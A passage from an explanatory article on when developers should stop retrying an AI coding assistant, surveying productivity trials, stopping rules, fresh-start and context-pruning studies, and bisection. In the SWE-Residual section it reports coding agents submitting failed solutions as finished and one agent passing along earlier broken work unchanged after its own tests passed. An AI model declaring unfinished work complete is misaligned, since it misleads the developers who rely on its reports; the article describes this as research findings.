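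METR started another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that the new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

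METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were probably missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were assigned to be done without AI.

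These gaps probably make AI look less useful than it was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate by how much. In the observed data, AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that it would save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the top of the observed range, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD makes clear that this is a deliberately generous guess about the missing data, but it suggests that selection could hide a substantial benefit.

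Some developers also did other work while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. This makes spirals harder to measure too. An agent might spend an hour repairing its own bad fixes while the developer is busy elsewhere, and the developer loses almost no time until they come back and have to work out what it has done.

Lijo also compared total hours for the returning developers and found a saving of 25%, instead of 18%. In the first trial, counting total hours had made AI look worse. If time-consuming spirals had become more common, one would expect the same pattern again, so the reversal is mildly encouraging. But the evidence is very weak, because it comes from about ten people and so much data is missing.

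Later estimates of the benefit are larger but don't come from randomized trials. For example, Kwa (2026) analyzes Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output there. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

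This research is hard to combine because the studies use different methods. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, though individual studies typically used only five. They conclude that assistants can make developers more productive, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every situation.

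### Feeling faster

Developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI but thought they had saved 20%. That misjudgement is the trial's most important result for a developer deciding whether to disengage. The slowdown may be out of date, but the misjudgement is less tied to particular models because it concerns how people estimate time.

People continue to report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of this difference is reasonable, since people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For the same reason, METR (2026) treats the time savings in an analysis of coding-agent transcripts as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

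METR has doubts about the lower figures too. It looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold value or more, and concluded that the two whose public output it could see were both exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Current tools may well save most developers time, but a survey can't show how much.

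The developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI helped overall, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also had some idea of where AI would be more useful. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank.

This could happen because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. Anthony suspects that enjoyment also plays a part, because working with an AI is more pleasant than struggling with a bug alone, and people remember that the AI solved it but forget how long it took. Fortune reported that another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, conceded afterwards that AI might have hampered him.

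Enjoyment can't be the whole reason people feel more productive with AI. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) followed 95 professional engineers from October 2024 to April 2025. The engineers consistently felt more productive with AI, even as their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and mental load. The study didn't measure their actual productivity, so they may have been right.

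An assistant produces code, explanations and new things to try within seconds, and this visible activity may be enough to create a feeling of progress even if the diagnosis is wrong. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

METR asked developers about the time saved only once, at the end of the study, so it didn't measure their sense of progress while they were stuck on a bug. That sense might be more accurate in the middle of a session, when the failures are fresh, or less accurate, because they don't yet know how the session will end. Still, experienced developers working on their own projects couldn't tell whether AI had saved them time, even after an average of eight or nine tasks with AI allowed. A developer in the middle of a single session has even less to go on, so the feeling that the next patch will work is a weak reason to try again.

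## When should a developer stop trying with the assistant?

A developer whose last patch has failed can try again with the assistant or fix the bug by hand. The better choice depends only on how long each would take from now on. The time already spent is lost either way, even if the sunk-cost effect makes it feel relevant.

### A rule for the next attempt

Suppose an attempt takes *c* minutes, including the test, and succeeds with probability *p*. Fixing the bug by hand takes *M* minutes. A developer who stops now needs *M* more minutes. One who makes a last attempt first will need, on average,

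*c* + (1 − *p*) × *M*

because the hand fix is still to come whenever the attempt fails. This is less than *M* if

*p* × *M* > *c*

With *c* = 8 and *M* = 60, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 8/60, or about 13%.

Under this rule, the developer considers only the next attempt. This is enough as long as *p* falls with every failure, because if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be.

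*p* should fall with each failed attempt, because each failure makes it more likely that the bug is one the assistant rarely fixes. Suppose 70% of bugs are easy for the assistant, with a 60% chance of a fix per attempt, and the other 30% are hard, with a 5% chance. The developer can't tell in advance which kind they have. Out of 100 bugs, the first attempt fixes 42 easy ones and 1.5 hard ones on average, a success rate of 43.5%. That leaves 28 easy bugs and 28.5 hard ones, so after one failure the bug is about equally likely to be either kind. If every earlier attempt has failed, the chance of success is 32% on the second attempt, 21% on the third and 13% on the fourth.

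The fourth attempt would save an average of 7.9 minutes and cost 8, so the developer should stop after three failures.

This assumes that failed attempts do no damage. In the midnight-orders example, they left behind patches that somebody had to untangle. If every failure adds *d* minutes to the hand fix, another attempt is worthwhile only if

*p* × *M* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *M* now includes the minutes that earlier failures have added. With *d* = 15, the hand fix takes 90 minutes after two failures. The third attempt would then save an average of 19.0 minutes and cost 19.8, so the developer should stop after two.

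The table shows the average total time per bug, in minutes, for different stopping points.

| Failures before switching to a hand fix | Failures do no damage | Each failure adds 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never asks the assistant) | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 33.7 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 33.7 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 52.4 |
| 10 | 39.4 | 66.3 |

Stopping one attempt too late makes little difference in either column. A developer who allows up to ten attempts loses less than six minutes compared with the best stopping point if failures do no damage, but would have been better off never asking the assistant if they do. Saving the code before the first attempt and restoring it after each failure keeps the developer close to the column where failures do no damage.

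### What the rule assumes

These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess all of them. METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, so a guess at *p* in the middle of a session deserves little trust. It may help to write down an estimate of *M* before the first attempt, when the developer has no earlier attempts to justify.

The rule also assumes that the test shows immediately whether a fix has worked, that fixing the bug by hand will succeed, and that attempts on the same bug are independent. Under the last assumption, each attempt at a hard bug has a one in twenty chance of success, however many times the assistant has already failed.

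The last assumption matters most when fixing the bug by hand would take a long time. If the developer barely knows the code and would need four hours, the threshold drops to 8/240, or about 3%. The assistant has a 5% chance per attempt even on a hard bug, so under the rule this developer would never stop. But if the assistant has no chance on the hard bugs, the same developer should stop after five failures. A developer who depends heavily on the assistant therefore needs to know whether it can solve the bug at all, which is hard to tell from within the conversation.

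*M* is the time the best alternative would take. That alternative might be fixing the bug by hand, asking a colleague who wrote the code, or following a good tutorial.

### The Debugging Decay Index

In the worked example, the assistant is as good on its tenth attempt as on its first. Real assistants may get worse, because failed attempts accumulate in the context. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to measure how quickly repeated debugging stops working. They gave 18 models the short Python problems of a benchmark called HumanEval, let them try to repair their failed solutions, and fitted the results to an exponential curve:

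*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × exp(−λ*t*)

*E*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the first try, *t* is the number of debugging attempts since then, and *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*. The decay rate λ is higher for models that lose effectiveness faster. The curve gives an "intervention point", the number of attempts after which effectiveness has dropped by θ percent:

*t*(θ) = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

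The result is rounded up to a whole attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a λ of 1.33, so its effectiveness halves within one attempt and drops by 80% within two. Qwen2.5-Coder has a λ of 0.46, so its effectiveness halves within two attempts and drops by 80% within four.

The curve fitted 13 of the 18 models very well and three poorly, including a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the problems on the first try and the rest on the second, which left too few data points to fit a curve. By early 2025, HumanEval was therefore too easy to show how the best models behave when they are stuck.

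The main objection to the index is that the success rate can fall without the assistant getting worse, because the easy problems are solved first and later attempts face increasingly difficult ones. In the worked example, the chance of success drops from 43.5% to 13% in four attempts, although the assistant never gets worse at any bug. Fitting the same exponential curve to the first six attempts of that example gives a λ of about 0.4 and explains 99% of the variation. That is an excellent fit by Adnan and Kuhn's standard, and the decay rate is close to Qwen2.5-Coder's, so the curve alone can't show whether an assistant is getting worse or the remaining problems are harder.

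Their second experiment is better evidence. They tested nine of the models, kept the limit of six attempts, and cleared the conversation at the intervention point so that each model started again with only the original problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
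| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

With a fresh start, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 13 more of the 164 problems, and Llama 3.1 solved 16 more. Clearing the conversation didn't make the remaining problems any easier, so their difficulty can't fully explain the earlier failures. Something about the old conversation was also hindering these models.

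The evidence is weak for the stronger models. Codestral and Devstral each solved one problem fewer with the earlier fresh start, and most of the gains among models already above 90% were only a handful of problems, which could be luck. The experiment also doesn't show that the formula picks the right moment, because Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare their intervention points with fresh starts at arbitrary times. The earlier point worked better for six models and the later one for three.

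### When a fresh start pays

The stopping rule extends to fresh starts. Suppose that describing the problem again takes *r* extra minutes and that an attempt in a new conversation succeeds with probability *q*. If the developer plans one last attempt before fixing the bug by hand, the new conversation is better when

(*q* − *p*) × *M* > *r*

If fixing the bug by hand would take an hour and starting a fresh conversation takes three minutes of extra explanation, a fresh start is worthwhile when its chance of success, *q*, exceeds the current conversation's chance, *p*, by more than five percentage points. Under pure selection, the earlier failed attempts don't lower the current conversation's chance of success, so *q* equals *p* and a fresh start wastes three minutes.

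Tests on harder tasks and newer models give a mixed picture of that difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 failed solutions that cheaper agents had submitted as finished. They then gave five recent agents the same tasks, starting either from the original code or from the failed solution. These are the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks:

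| Agent | Solved from the original code | Solved from the failed solution | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

(The last column covers only runs that started from a failed solution.)

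Differences between tasks can't explain these gaps, because each agent attempted the same tasks from both the original code and a failed solution. Half of the failed solutions already passed at least 98.4% of the tests. The agents inspected the earlier work and mostly kept it. None went back to the original code, though they could have. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash reviewed the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work unchanged. That solution failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the agent had passed when it started from the original code.

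Nobody told the agents that the earlier attempt had failed, whereas a developer in an error spiral usually tells the assistant. Reporting the failure might close part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Li and colleagues read 30 of GPT-6-Sol's failed runs and found that in 11 of them it had identified the defect, tried to repair it and still failed.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on real software issues, with several runs for many of the issues. To simulate a restart, they cut off a run after 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and substituted another recorded run on the same issue, with both runs sharing a fixed token budget. Letting the first run continue solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 set-ups.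 Seven set-ups were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting solved a tiny fraction more issues but used more tokens. With one agent and a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of issues, compared with 20.7% when the least promising-looking half of the runs were restarted.

The same data contain strong evidence of selection. On a scale where 1 means that all runs on an issue end the same way, the four combinations of model and software scored between 0.71 and 0.82. An agent that fails on an issue once will probably fail on it again, with or without a fresh start.

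Early warning signs also didn't help to choose between attempts. Given one successful and one failed run on the same issue, the researchers' models picked the successful one about half the time after 20,000 tokens, which is no better than chance. By then, 87.5% of the runs in the largest collection had executed tests. A developer who abandons an agent's run because the first few minutes look clumsy is probably only making it repeat the early work. Bulut (2026) found something similar in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, using two small models and 89 maths problems. Continuing the model's own reasoning beat starting again in all nine comparisons with matched budgets.

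These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the restarts happened at different moments. Srinivasan's team interrupted runs that hadn't failed yet, so a restart discarded useful exploration along with any mistakes. Li's team restarted after finished attempts had failed. An error spiral is more like Li's case, since each attempt ends with a failed fix. A reasonable policy is to let an agent finish its attempt and consider a fresh start only after seeing the result.

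The benefit of a fresh start depends heavily on what carries over from the old attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor trained to stop runs that seemed likely to fail. At its most aggressive setting, about four in ten of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped runs from nothing raised the share of issues solved by Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because it rescued barely more runs than it ruined. The share rose to 71.8% when the new conversation could also look at the old code changes and choose whether to use them.

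Repairing code is sometimes clearly better than rewriting it from scratch. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 27 programs for Huawei's AI chips that ran but gave slightly wrong numbers. The repair agent fixed 18 of them (66.7%). A system that rewrote each program from scratch succeeded on 11 (40.7%), even with three tries.

The comparison favours repair in two ways. The repair agent had a library of known faults, and without it the number of fixes dropped to 13. The researchers had also picked programs that the rewriting system had already got wrong once, which put that system at a disadvantage. The result still makes sense, because the programs were nearly right and an independent check measured how far off the numbers were after every attempt. The software saved the best version and returned to it after two consecutive attempts without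 improvement. A developer in a spiral usually has neither this kind of measurement nor a saved best version.

Sun and colleagues also tested more elaborate stopping rules, which looked for signs such as alternating between fixes. When they removed these rules but kept fixed limits on the number of attempts, the success rate stayed at 18 of 27 and the cost fell. This is weak evidence because they tested so few programs, but it suggests that a simple limit on attempts may provide most of the benefit.

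### How people stop in practice

In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 21 students and five professional developers to build a web page with ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o), with no time limit. Afterwards, they asked the participants whether they had wanted to give up on ChatGPT at any point, and checked the answers against the recordings. Seventeen of the 26 had wanted to give up.

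The odds of giving up were 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones, and roughly three times as high with partly helpful ones. For someone with a 20% chance of giving up, or odds of 1 to 4, an 11-fold increase gives odds of 11 to 4, or a 73% chance. Each additional prompt was associated with about 17% lower odds of giving up.

The 17% figure could reflect sunk cost or selection. People may become more committed the more prompts they write. But people who give up also stop writing prompts, so their counts stay low, while patient people and people who are making progress keep going. The data can't separate these explanations because the researchers recorded whether a participant *ever* wanted to give up and used that one answer for all of the person's subtasks. The figure therefore compares people who wrote many prompts with people who wrote few, and doesn't show that anyone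 became less willing to stop as a session went on.

To test for sunk cost, researchers would have to record whether people continue after each failed answer, and compare people who have spent different amounts of effort on the same bug but have the same chance of fixing it. A programming version of the theatre-ticket experiment could give some participants a long conversation that someone else had written.

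The professionals gave up sooner than the students as the number of prompts grew. The sample included only five professionals, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect from the stopping rule. Experienced developers can usually fix a bug by hand faster, so they need a higher chance of success to justify another prompt, and fewer failures are enough to bring their estimate below that threshold.

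One participant, a professional, quit after four failed attempts and found a useful tutorial online. Another, a student, carried on through ten failures, blamed themselves and never looked for an alternative. Persisting could have been reasonable for someone who couldn't have built the page alone, but the tutorial was available to the student too. The student may have overestimated *M* by considering only ChatGPT and working alone.

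Developers still face this decision with newer models. Tie and colleagues repeated the study with six professionals and GPT-5.1, which could often produce most of the page in one go. Problems arose during later corrections. One participant said that "the more I try to fix this, the worse it gets". Another spent more than 20 minutes following the model's suggestions to add animations that the task didn't require.

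### Limits and warning signs

Official advice on when to stop is simpler than any of these models. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code recommended clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better first prompt. Cursor's guide to working with agents suggested starting a new conversation when the agent seems confused or keeps making the same mistakes, but gave no number.

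A wrong first answer and two failed corrections make three failures, the same limit as in the simpler version of the worked example. But that limit was for switching to fixing the bug by hand. Starting a new conversation takes only a few minutes, so a developer with good reason to doubt the diagnosis can do it sooner. Zeller's ten-minute limit on informal debugging is even stricter, since it leaves time for little more than one eight-minute attempt.

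A fixed limit on attempts is easy to follow, but it is the same for every kind of failure. The result of each attempt can show whether *p*, *M* or *d* has changed.

After each failed attempt, the developer can ask which possible causes it ruled out. Ruling out none is one warning sign. A failure that eliminates a cause shortens the hand fix, which makes *d* negative. If the fourth attempt in the worked example would save ten minutes of later searching even if it failed, it would be worth an average of 16.6 minutes instead of 7.9, and the developer should make it. If the last two failures have eliminated nothing, there is no such benefit, and *p* has also fallen. An experiment that could disprove the diagnosis is then a better use of eight minutes than another patch.

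*An old error coming back* is a worse sign. It often means the latest patch has undone an earlier one, so the changes now depend on each other and fixing the code by hand will take longer. It also suggests the assistant is returning to ideas that have already failed, so its next attempt isn't independent of the earlier ones and is less likely to succeed than a count of failures would suggest. A developer who sees this should go back to the last saved version before doing anything else.

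The third sign is that the test passes but *nobody can explain why the fix works*. The rule assumes that a successful attempt saves all the time a fix by hand would take, but an unexplained success may save much less. If one in three such fixes is false and each false one adds 90 minutes of work later, a success saves an average of 30 minutes instead of 60. An eight-minute attempt is then worthwhile only if it has at least about a 27% chance of success, so the developer in the worked example should stop after two failures instead of three. The lock in the midnight-orders example would have failed this check on the first morning, because nobody could have named an order it had saved.

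## What should be kept and what discarded after stopping?

When a developer stops, the session contains useful evidence as well as the wrong diagnosis. After four patches to the midnight report, the shop's developer knows which nights lost orders, that the losses continued with the lock in place, and that one order appeared twice. Copying the whole transcript into a new conversation would keep these observations but also reintroduce the collision theory. Starting with none of it would lose several nights of observations, and the original description of the problem may well lead the assistant back to the same theory.

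### A probability for each inference

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes LOCI, a method for finding which inferences made a conversation go wrong. Each inference rules out some possible answers. Suppose a customer tells a booking assistant "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. This rules out the right flight, so the customer will reject whatever the assistant proposes, but the rejection doesn't show which inference was wrong.

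LOCI goes back to all the answers that the rejection leaves open, including those the assistant had excluded. An answer that requires only one inference to be wrong generally gets a higher probability than an answer that requires three. The score of an inference is the total probability of the answers it excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every answer x that inference i excludes

Here b(x) is the probability of answer x after the rejection, and cᵢ estimates the chance that inference i has excluded the truth.

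The same arithmetic works for the midnight orders, with invented numbers. Suppose the developer has given up the collision theory and starts with three other causes, all equally likely. The developer has two inferences from the session and is 95% confident in the first, that the missing orders were already in the database when the report started. The developer is 80% confident in the second, that the lock helped and so the fault must lie in the timing of the two jobs. For each inference, the developer multiplies a cause's probability by the confidence in the inference if it allows that cause, or by the remainder (5% or 20%) if it excludes it.

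| Possible cause | Orders were in the database | The lock helped | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report starts before the import has finished | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 17% |
| The query covers the wrong hours | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 79% |
| The import job loses orders | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4% |

The inference about the database excludes the first and last causes, so its score is 21%. The inference about the lock excludes the last two and scores 83%.

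LOCI then compares the highest-scoring inference with two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, LOCI removes the inference automatically. If it is between the two, LOCI checks with the user, and if it is below the lower one, LOCI keeps all the remaining inferences. With thresholds of 30% and 90%, the developer would check whether the lock had really helped. That night's orders would show that there were no late ones to lose, so this inference would be removed. The remaining inference, about the database, scores 21%, which is below the lower threshold, so it stays.

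Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI on guessing games and dialogues, not on debugging. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played Twenty Questions and produced its own misunderstandings. The researchers counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the model needed after a wrong guess. LOCI reduced the average count by 46% to 79% compared with the best competing method, depending on whether the game was about animals, food, objects or places. Part of this advantage came from removing some inferences without checking them, which the competing methods that searched for the error couldn't do. When LOCI also had to check every suspect inference, the reduction was 35% to 50%.

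Restarting from nothing took an average of 42 further interactions, compared with 8 for LOCI. In a simpler version of the game with 200 species of bird, restarting took 428 and LOCI 21. But in dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, restarting took only 3.2 and LOCI 2.6, because a single question could recover each lost requirement. How much to keep therefore depends on how much time or work it would take to recover the information. The shop's developer can rerun a query in seconds but would need a night to replace an observation about the nightly report.

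The researchers also asked Llama to find its own mistakes, and recovery cost 41% less on average when LOCI chose what to check instead. They suspect that the misreadings that caused the failure also distorted Llama's diagnosis of it. A current model might do better, but this is a reason to be careful about asking the assistant in the old conversation where it went wrong.

LOCI is hard to use for debugging mainly because it needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. If nobody had thought of the query's hours, the example would have only two causes left. The inference about the database would then score 100% and the one about the lock 20%, so the method would discard the true inference and keep the false one. Without a complete list, the scores are better used to prompt people to ask which belief, if wrong, would open up the most plausible alternatives.

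### Leaving out the assistant's answers

A developer can also take a cruder approach that needs no probabilities, keeping their own messages and dropping the assistant's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chats, including some about code. Four models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, answered users' messages with different amounts of the earlier conversation in context, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

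Replacing the assistant's past answers with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange was often as good as keeping everything, and dropping all the assistant's answers lowered quality slightly. Dropping the user's earlier messages as well made the results much worse.

Ordinary chats are a fairly easy test, because 36.4% of the messages made sense on their own, unlike a debugging message such as "It still doesn't work." But the study also found that old answers can do harm. According to another model's labels, GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from its earlier answers in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), and in 30 of these it was incorrect code. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis, then for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, which introduced a bug. It wrote the code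 correctly when the earlier answer was not in its context.

A later study, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results for code. In 2,973 simulated conversations where the user revealed a task in pieces, the researchers replaced each of the assistant's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score on code fell by 0.133.

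On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). A developer in an error spiral already has a failure, so the first figure is more relevant. But it covers several kinds of task, and some of those failures might have become successes on a second try without the replacement.

Coding results may have been worse because later messages referred to a program that existed only in the deleted answers. During debugging, the program is in files, so a developer can drop the conversation without losing the code.

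The researchers also removed single answers from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one removal improved the result, but most removals changed nothing and about one in ten made the result worse. An answer's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether removing it would help, so deleting the last few messages is not a dependable shortcut. Luck probably accounts for some of the improvements, since each conversation had about six chances to improve. When the researchers repeated 60 of the removals with the largest effects twice, only 43 changed the result in the same direction every time.

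Removing all of the assistant's mistakes from the midnight-orders conversation would still have left the developer's mistaken statement that the lock had worked.

### Cleaning up after the midnight orders

The shop's developer can deal with all this in four steps. Nobody has tested the steps together, so their order is a matter of judgement.

The developer starts by saving the patched version somewhere else, in case something in it is useful in a new conversation, and then returns the code to the last known state, the version from before the lock. The patched version shouldn't stay in the working files, since the agents in the *SWE-Residual* experiments mostly kept the failed work they found there. Restoring the code won't reset the nightly schedule if that is stored elsewhere, and it won't remove the duplicate order that a retry wrote to the database. Unless the developer removes the duplicate,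 the next report will show a symptom unrelated to the original bug.

Next, the developer *writes down the observations without the interpretations*:

| What the conversation says | What somebody observed |
|---|---|
| The two jobs collide | Both jobs run around midnight, but nobody has checked whether they overlap |
| The lock worked | The report was complete on a night with no orders after eleven |
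| The lock sometimes fails | Two nights later, three late orders were missing with the lock in place |
| The import job gives up waiting | Orders were still missing after the retries went in |
| The report still starts too early | Orders were still missing after a ten-minute delay |

Only the right-hand column should go into a new conversation. Failed fixes belong in that column too, as long as the notes record what changed and what happened next. Writing the list also exposes gaps in the information, such as the times of the missing orders, which all turned out to be between 23:00 and midnight.

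The developer then reproduces the fault in the smallest program that shows it, by removing parts and checking each time whether the fault is still there. The developer can copy the table, put in one order from 23:30 on a November evening, and run the query by hand. The order doesn't appear in the result. This version has no import job, website or schedule, so none of them can be necessary for the fault. The developer can then add an order from 22:30 and one from 23:30 in July, which both appear, leaving a single query and three test orders.

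If removing a part makes the fault disappear, the developer puts that part back and removes something else. The part isn't necessarily the cause, since removing it may have changed the timing, which matters for bugs like deadlocks.

Finally, the developer *decides who or what should try next*. Starting over with the same assistant makes most sense when the notes contain something the first conversation lacked, though several of the weaker models on HumanEval improved after a fresh start even without new information. If the new conversation reaches the same wrong diagnosis, switching to another model is more likely to help than a third conversation, because repeated runs of one agent on the same issue tend to end the same way. The other model could still make the same mistake, since two jobs running at midnight would make many people think of a collision.

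A colleague is worth interrupting when the missing knowledge isn't in the code, such as why somebody once decided to subtract two hours. Working by hand is best when reading the small program would be quicker than describing it to anyone, as is now true of the midnight orders bug. Whoever takes over should see the notes and the small program before hearing about the collision, because a question like "does this look like a locking problem?" would lead them to start from the same assumption.

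### Searching the past versions

If a program used to work, the developer can search for the change that broke it by *bisection*, which requires no theory of the cause. The developer takes an old version that passes a test and a newer one that fails it, then tests the version halfway between them. If that version fails, the breaking change is in the first half of the history; otherwise, it is in the second. Each test halves the number of versions left to search, so about ten tests are enough for a thousand versions. Git, a widely used system for saving versions of code, has a command that automates the search.

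*Time Travel* (Wang and Hong, 2025) explains that the method assumes the test gives a clear, repeatable result and that once the fault has appeared, every later version has it too. According to the paper, real projects often break these assumptions. A single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so if each of ten tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, the search succeeds only about 60% of the time. Waiting for the nightly report would be a bad test because a faulty version passes on any quiet night. The small program with its 23:30 order is more reliable because it gives the same result every time.

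In the case of the midnight orders, the developer could also go wrong by marking October's version as good without running the test on it, because the reports were fine in October. Every later version would then fail, and bisection would point to the first change after October's version, even if that change was harmless. If the developer does run the test, October's version fails too. Bisection can't start from there, but the developer now knows that something other than the code changed at the end of October.

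Bisection shows which change introduced a fault but not why, so a very large change can still leave a lot of code to read.

Wang and Hong also built a tool in which a language model reads the changes at each step and judges whether the version is good or bad. OpenAI's o1-mini made every judgement correctly in 23 of 31 searches, and a specially trained open model did so in 25. All the failures involved error handling or start-up safeguards. Newer models would probably do better, but the design relies on the assistant's opinion at every step, which a developer leaving an error spiral wants to avoid. It seems safer to have the assistant write the test and then judge each version by whether it passes.

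### Does a break help?

Many developers say the solution to a bug came to them on a walk. Psychologists call setting a problem aside *incubation*. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that it does. The review covered 117 studies, and people who took a break scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (d = 0.29), according to *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

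*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 195 results from 52 studies, found an effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). An effect of that size would put the average person who took a break ahead of about 65% of those who didn't.

These benefits are modest, and they were measured on puzzles and creative tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more with creative tasks, which have many possible answers, than with insight puzzles. A bug usually has one cause, so it is more like a puzzle. The standard experiment also gives both groups the same working time, not counting the break, whereas a developer who stops for ten minutes loses that time unless there is other work to do.

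One explanation for the benefit of a break is that it helps people forget misleading hints. This fits error spirals well, because a wrong diagnosis is a kind of misleading hint. Gilhooly describes an experiment in which people tried to solve word puzzles after seeing misleading hints. They were more likely to succeed after a break if they had forgotten the hints, and longer breaks made them forget more. Liu's team found that the effect depended on the kind of hint, but in their abstract they call the effect of misleading hints "stronger and more negative" while interpreting it as a benefit, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from that result.

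The break may not need to be long. In another experiment that Gilhooly reviews, people worked on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck. A break helped them, and it made no difference whether it lasted 4 or 12 minutes, or whether they spent it doing a crossword or leafing through newspapers.

The evidence on what to do during a break is inconsistent. Sio and Ormerod found smaller benefits when people filled the break with demanding work, but Liu's team found that how demanding the work was made no difference. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* describes an experiment by Baird and colleagues in which an easy task helped, but rest and a harder task did not. Later experiments with a similar easy task found no advantage. Sleeping on the problem may be no better than staying awake. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, the groups that slept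 solved 67% and 73% of the matchstick puzzles at the second attempt, while the groups that stayed awake solved 91% and 88%. The groups were small, so this doesn't show that sleep does harm.

A break does not remove the wrong diagnosis from the assistant's context, so the developer should open a new conversation on returning. The developer should also write the notes before leaving, because people can forget useful observations along with misleading ideas.

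## Can an assistant show how likely it is to be wrong?

The stopping rule depends on *p*, the chance that the next attempt will work, and developers estimate it badly. An assistant could estimate *p* instead. To be useful, its confidence would have to match how often it is right and be lower for the bugs it gets wrong than for the bugs it fixes.

### Calibration and discrimination

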